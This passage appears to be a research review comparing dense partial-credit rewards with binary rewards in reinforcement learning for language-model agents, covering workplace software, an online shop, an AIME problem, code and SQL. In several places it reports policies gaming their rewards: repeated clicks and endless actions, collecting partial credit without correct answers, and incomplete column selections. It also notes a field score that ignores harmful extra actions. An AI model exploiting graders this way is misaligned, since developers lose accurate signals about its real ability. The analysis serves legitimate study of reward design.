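The two clicks differ by three edits and the longer one has 14 characters, so the similarity is 0.79. The policy gets more than three quarters of the credit for pressing the wrong button. The sparse reward gives the same click 0.1, plus another 0.1 if the response follows the required format.

So even the reward that Zhuang and colleagues call sparse includes a little partial credit. It also subtracts 0.9 if any text follows the closing marker. A penalty that large should have removed any gain from the endless actions, so the piecewise reward may have lacked it. In that case, the two rewards differed in more than density.

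With the sparse reward, success on the WorkArena benchmark rose from 2.6% to 36.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 9.4% to 39.6% at 7 billion, and from 23.8% to 46.8% at 14 billion. Each model went through a short stage of imitation before reinforcement learning, but imitation alone raised success to only 26.6%, 27.3% and 30.2%.

### A nearly correct database

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with an agent that handles requests to an online shop. The agent looks up a customer, an order and a product over several turns, then changes the shop's database. A program compares the final database with the one a correct sequence of actions would leave.

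The binary reward is 1 only if the whole task succeeds. The dense reward is based on the share of required database fields that are correct at the end. If an exchange should change three fields and the agent gets two right, it earns about 0.67 instead of 0. This partial credit depends on matching the end state of a reference solution, so the agent may reach that state by any route.

The design isolates the effect of the reward unusually well. In each of five runs, the researchers collected one batch of attempts from the untrained Qwen3-14B and trained every version on that batch. They also limited the size of the updates so that no version could score higher just by changing the model more. The scores below are the average share of required fields that each version got right on 19 held-out tasks.

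| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.597 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.522 |
| Binary | 0.545 | 0.447 | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.484 |
| Dense, same credit for every turn | 0.541 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5 or 1) | 0.587 | 0.475 | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.611 | 0.560 |
| Dense, credit only where fields changed | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.471 | 0.539 | 0.553 | 0.510 |

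Binary training made the agent worse in four of the five runs, while dense training improved it in four, one of them by only 0.002. Reducing the dense reward to three levels kept 96% of its advantage over the binary reward, so a grader may not need a fine scale if it can separate a half-finished task from a complete failure. Rewards differed within only 65% of the groups under the binary reward, compared with 90% under the dense rewards.

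The score resembles the dense reward, which could have given the dense-trained model an unfair lead. But that model also completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks outright than the binary-trained model, even though binary training directly rewarded completion. The untrained model completed 36.7% of tasks, so binary training lowered the success rate by about 1.6 points and dense training raised it by about 3.6.

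The result needs caution because, even if training had no effect, an agent would improve in at least four of five runs almost one time in five. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the same trained models, scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159, while the average gain from dense training was only 0.041. Testing all the versions together removes any shift that affects them equally, but not the luck in each version's own attempts. The researchers estimate the difference between dense and binary training at 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). An 8-billion-parameter model also did better with dense credit, by 0.048 in three runs. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no difference, perhaps because it completed the necessary chain of actions in only 24% of attempts.

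The last row of the table shows a finer-grained version, which divides a single advantage among the turns that moved the database closer to the correct state. The evenly spread version instead gives every turn the full advantage of its attempt. The finer-grained version did worse in every run, and assigning the credit to random turns was about as harmful. The total credit also differed, but Zhou and colleagues ran another test with equal totals, on a different model and benchmark. There, putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every turn. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress happened in one turn, when the agent wrote to the database. But success also depended on first looking up the customer and the order, which doesn't change the database. The step-wise rubric's judge could read the reasoning in each step,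 whereas the program used here could only check the database.

Each version received a single update, which is enough to compare how the rewards initially change the policy but not to show the effects of longer training. The field score can also be exploited because it counts only the fields that the reference changes. An agent that makes the right exchange and also cancels another order loses no points. A policy would probably not have learned to do this in one update.

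### Five steps of one solution

Dense credit had its biggest success in the narrowest experiment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on one problem from AIME 2025, which is to count the pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 for which $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$.

The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is $67+51-1=117$. The dense reward gives points for five parts of this solution:

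| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Start on a correct algebraic route, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Find how $x$ and $y$ must be related | 0.05 |
| Apply the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Count the pairs in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtract the pair that was counted twice | 0.25 |

A 32-billion-parameter model judges the steps. The answer 117 always earns 1, and 118, the result of forgetting the overlap, always earns 0.6. An attempt loses 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer and 0.5 for not boxing its answer, but the reward can't fall below zero. Later steps earn more points because Clay and colleagues feared that a policy rewarded equally for each step might do three of them and stop. They added the penalty for repetition because policies often repeat early steps to collect more credit.

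The untrained model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Binary training raised this to 10.2%, and dense training to 92.2%. After fine-tuning on the correct solution, the model started at 26.6% and reached nearly the same rate with either reward (85.9% with binary training, 86.7% with dense). Credit for steps therefore helped most when correct answers were rare but the model could already produce parts of the solution.

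This shows that dense credit can get a policy past the point where binary training stalls, but not that the policy learned a method it could use on other problems, because training and testing used the same one. A policy that has memorized 117 earns full marks regardless of its working. Clay and colleagues read some of the successful solutions and found valid routes that differed from the one used for fine-tuning, which is some evidence against memorization. Besides giving credit for steps, the reward differed from a binary one in its penalties and its special mark for 118.

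The researchers trained a third version of the model to avoid the correct solution, until it never answered correctly. Neither reward then brought the right answer back, but under the dense reward the model's average score rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn.

Clay and colleagues interpret this as relearning the intermediate steps, but the policy could also earn 0.6 by answering 118 without doing any of them. Either way, it had earned nearly all the available partial credit without any correct answers. If every attempt in a group earns 0.6, training stalls just as it does when every attempt earns zero.

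The paper also reports a simpler test in which the model must produce an exact line from a film. The dense reward was text similarity, computed with the same formula as in the two-click example. A 1.7-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 0.5%, which rose to 10.0% with binary training and 48.8% with dense training. Text similarity worked here because the goal was the text, whereas a click with a nearly correct code still presses the wrong button. An 8-billion-parameter model that never produced the line at the start failed completely with both rewards. When fine-tuning had already taught the smaller model the line, the dense reward did slightly worse than the binary one, probably because it gave too much credit for close approximations.

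### Tests passed and columns found

Training on partial credit can produce a worse model than training on binary reward, even when the credit measures real progress. In code generation, the obvious partial credit is the share of tests that a program passes. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that using this share as the only reward gave worse results than rewarding only complete success, especially on harder benchmarks. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not solve the problem by itself. The paper's own method, which adjusts the credit further and combines it with the final outcome, did better than either version.

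*ACE-SQL* (2026) found a similar result for models that turn questions into database queries. One part of the system selects the columns the query will need. A reward for selecting exactly the target set improved this part by 2.7 points, while a dense reward for coverage that allowed for irrelevant columns improved it by only 0.8. With the dense reward, the whole system was 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning.

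The researchers suggest that the policy exploited the reward by choosing plausible but incomplete sets of columns. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve hacking. Both parts of the system were learning together, and the dense reward may have overwhelmed the signal for writing correct queries because it produced larger and more frequent updates.

For coding, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measured hacking directly and found that rewarding each test passed delayed it slightly, but not significantly, and barely changed its final level.

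### The cost of a training step

Most of these experiments compare policies after the same number of training steps, which can favor dense rewards that take a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) instead gives every method the same budget, in 1,668 training runs on six models. Its main dense reward needs no reference solution, because it scores each step of an answer by having the model continue from there several times and checking how often it succeeds.

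These continuations made up 91% of the text the models generated. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dense reward beat ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but it was 14.3 percentage points behind with the same amount of generated text and 7.8 points behind with the same training time.

This problem should be smaller for rubric rewards, since a judge can often mark a whole answer in one call. Yang's extra terms took almost no extra compute, so equal steps were a fair basis for that comparison. Another of the paper's findings applies even to rewards that take little compute. The gains from dense credit came early in training, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. Some of the apparent benefit of dense credit may just be faster learning. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the size of the updates, but a comparison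 that uses the same learning rate for both rewards doesn't rule it out.

### Accuracy and hacking

The table keeps the two outcomes apart. The accuracy column compares dense training with binary or sparse training.

| Study and task | Source of partial credit | Success before training | Accuracy with dense credit | Hacking with dense credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: physics | Form and consistency of the answer | 8.0% on PhysOlym-A | 4.9 to 8.9 points lower on three benchmarks, about equal on one | Inferred from the reward |
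| Zhuang and colleagues: workplace software | Text similarity to a reference action | 9.4% (7B model) | Lower | Repeated clicks and endless actions |
| Zhou and colleagues: online shop | Match with a reference end state | 36.7% | 5.2 points higher | Not measured |
| Clay and colleagues: one AIME problem | Five steps of a correct solution | 3.9% | 92.2%, against 10.2% | One model earned about 0.6 with no correct answers |
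| Wong and colleagues: coding | Tests passed | – | – | Slightly later, similar final level |

The source of the credit explains the results better than the success rate before training does. Dense credit did worse than binary reward where a wrong answer could earn much of the credit through units, fractions or similar text, and better where it rewarded something a correct solution needs, as in progressive point matching on long word problems. The results on passed tests and database columns don't fit this pattern, so rewarding real progress isn't enough to make dense credit do better. The results follow no clear pattern by success rate, since dense credit helped at 3.9% and 36.7% but hurt at 8.0% and 9.4%.

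The policy also had the least opportunity to find an exploit in the two successful experiments. One stopped after a single update, and the other used one problem with hand-picked steps and penalties for known tricks. Yang and Zhuang and colleagues trained for longer on many problems, which is closer to how developers would use such a reward.

Lower accuracy alone isn't evidence of hacking, as the competing explanation in *ACE-SQL* shows. To detect hacking, researchers have to count the undeserved points or unsound answers under both rewards. Yuan and colleagues came close when they counted miracle steps after training with the Rubric Reward Model and after training with binary grading.
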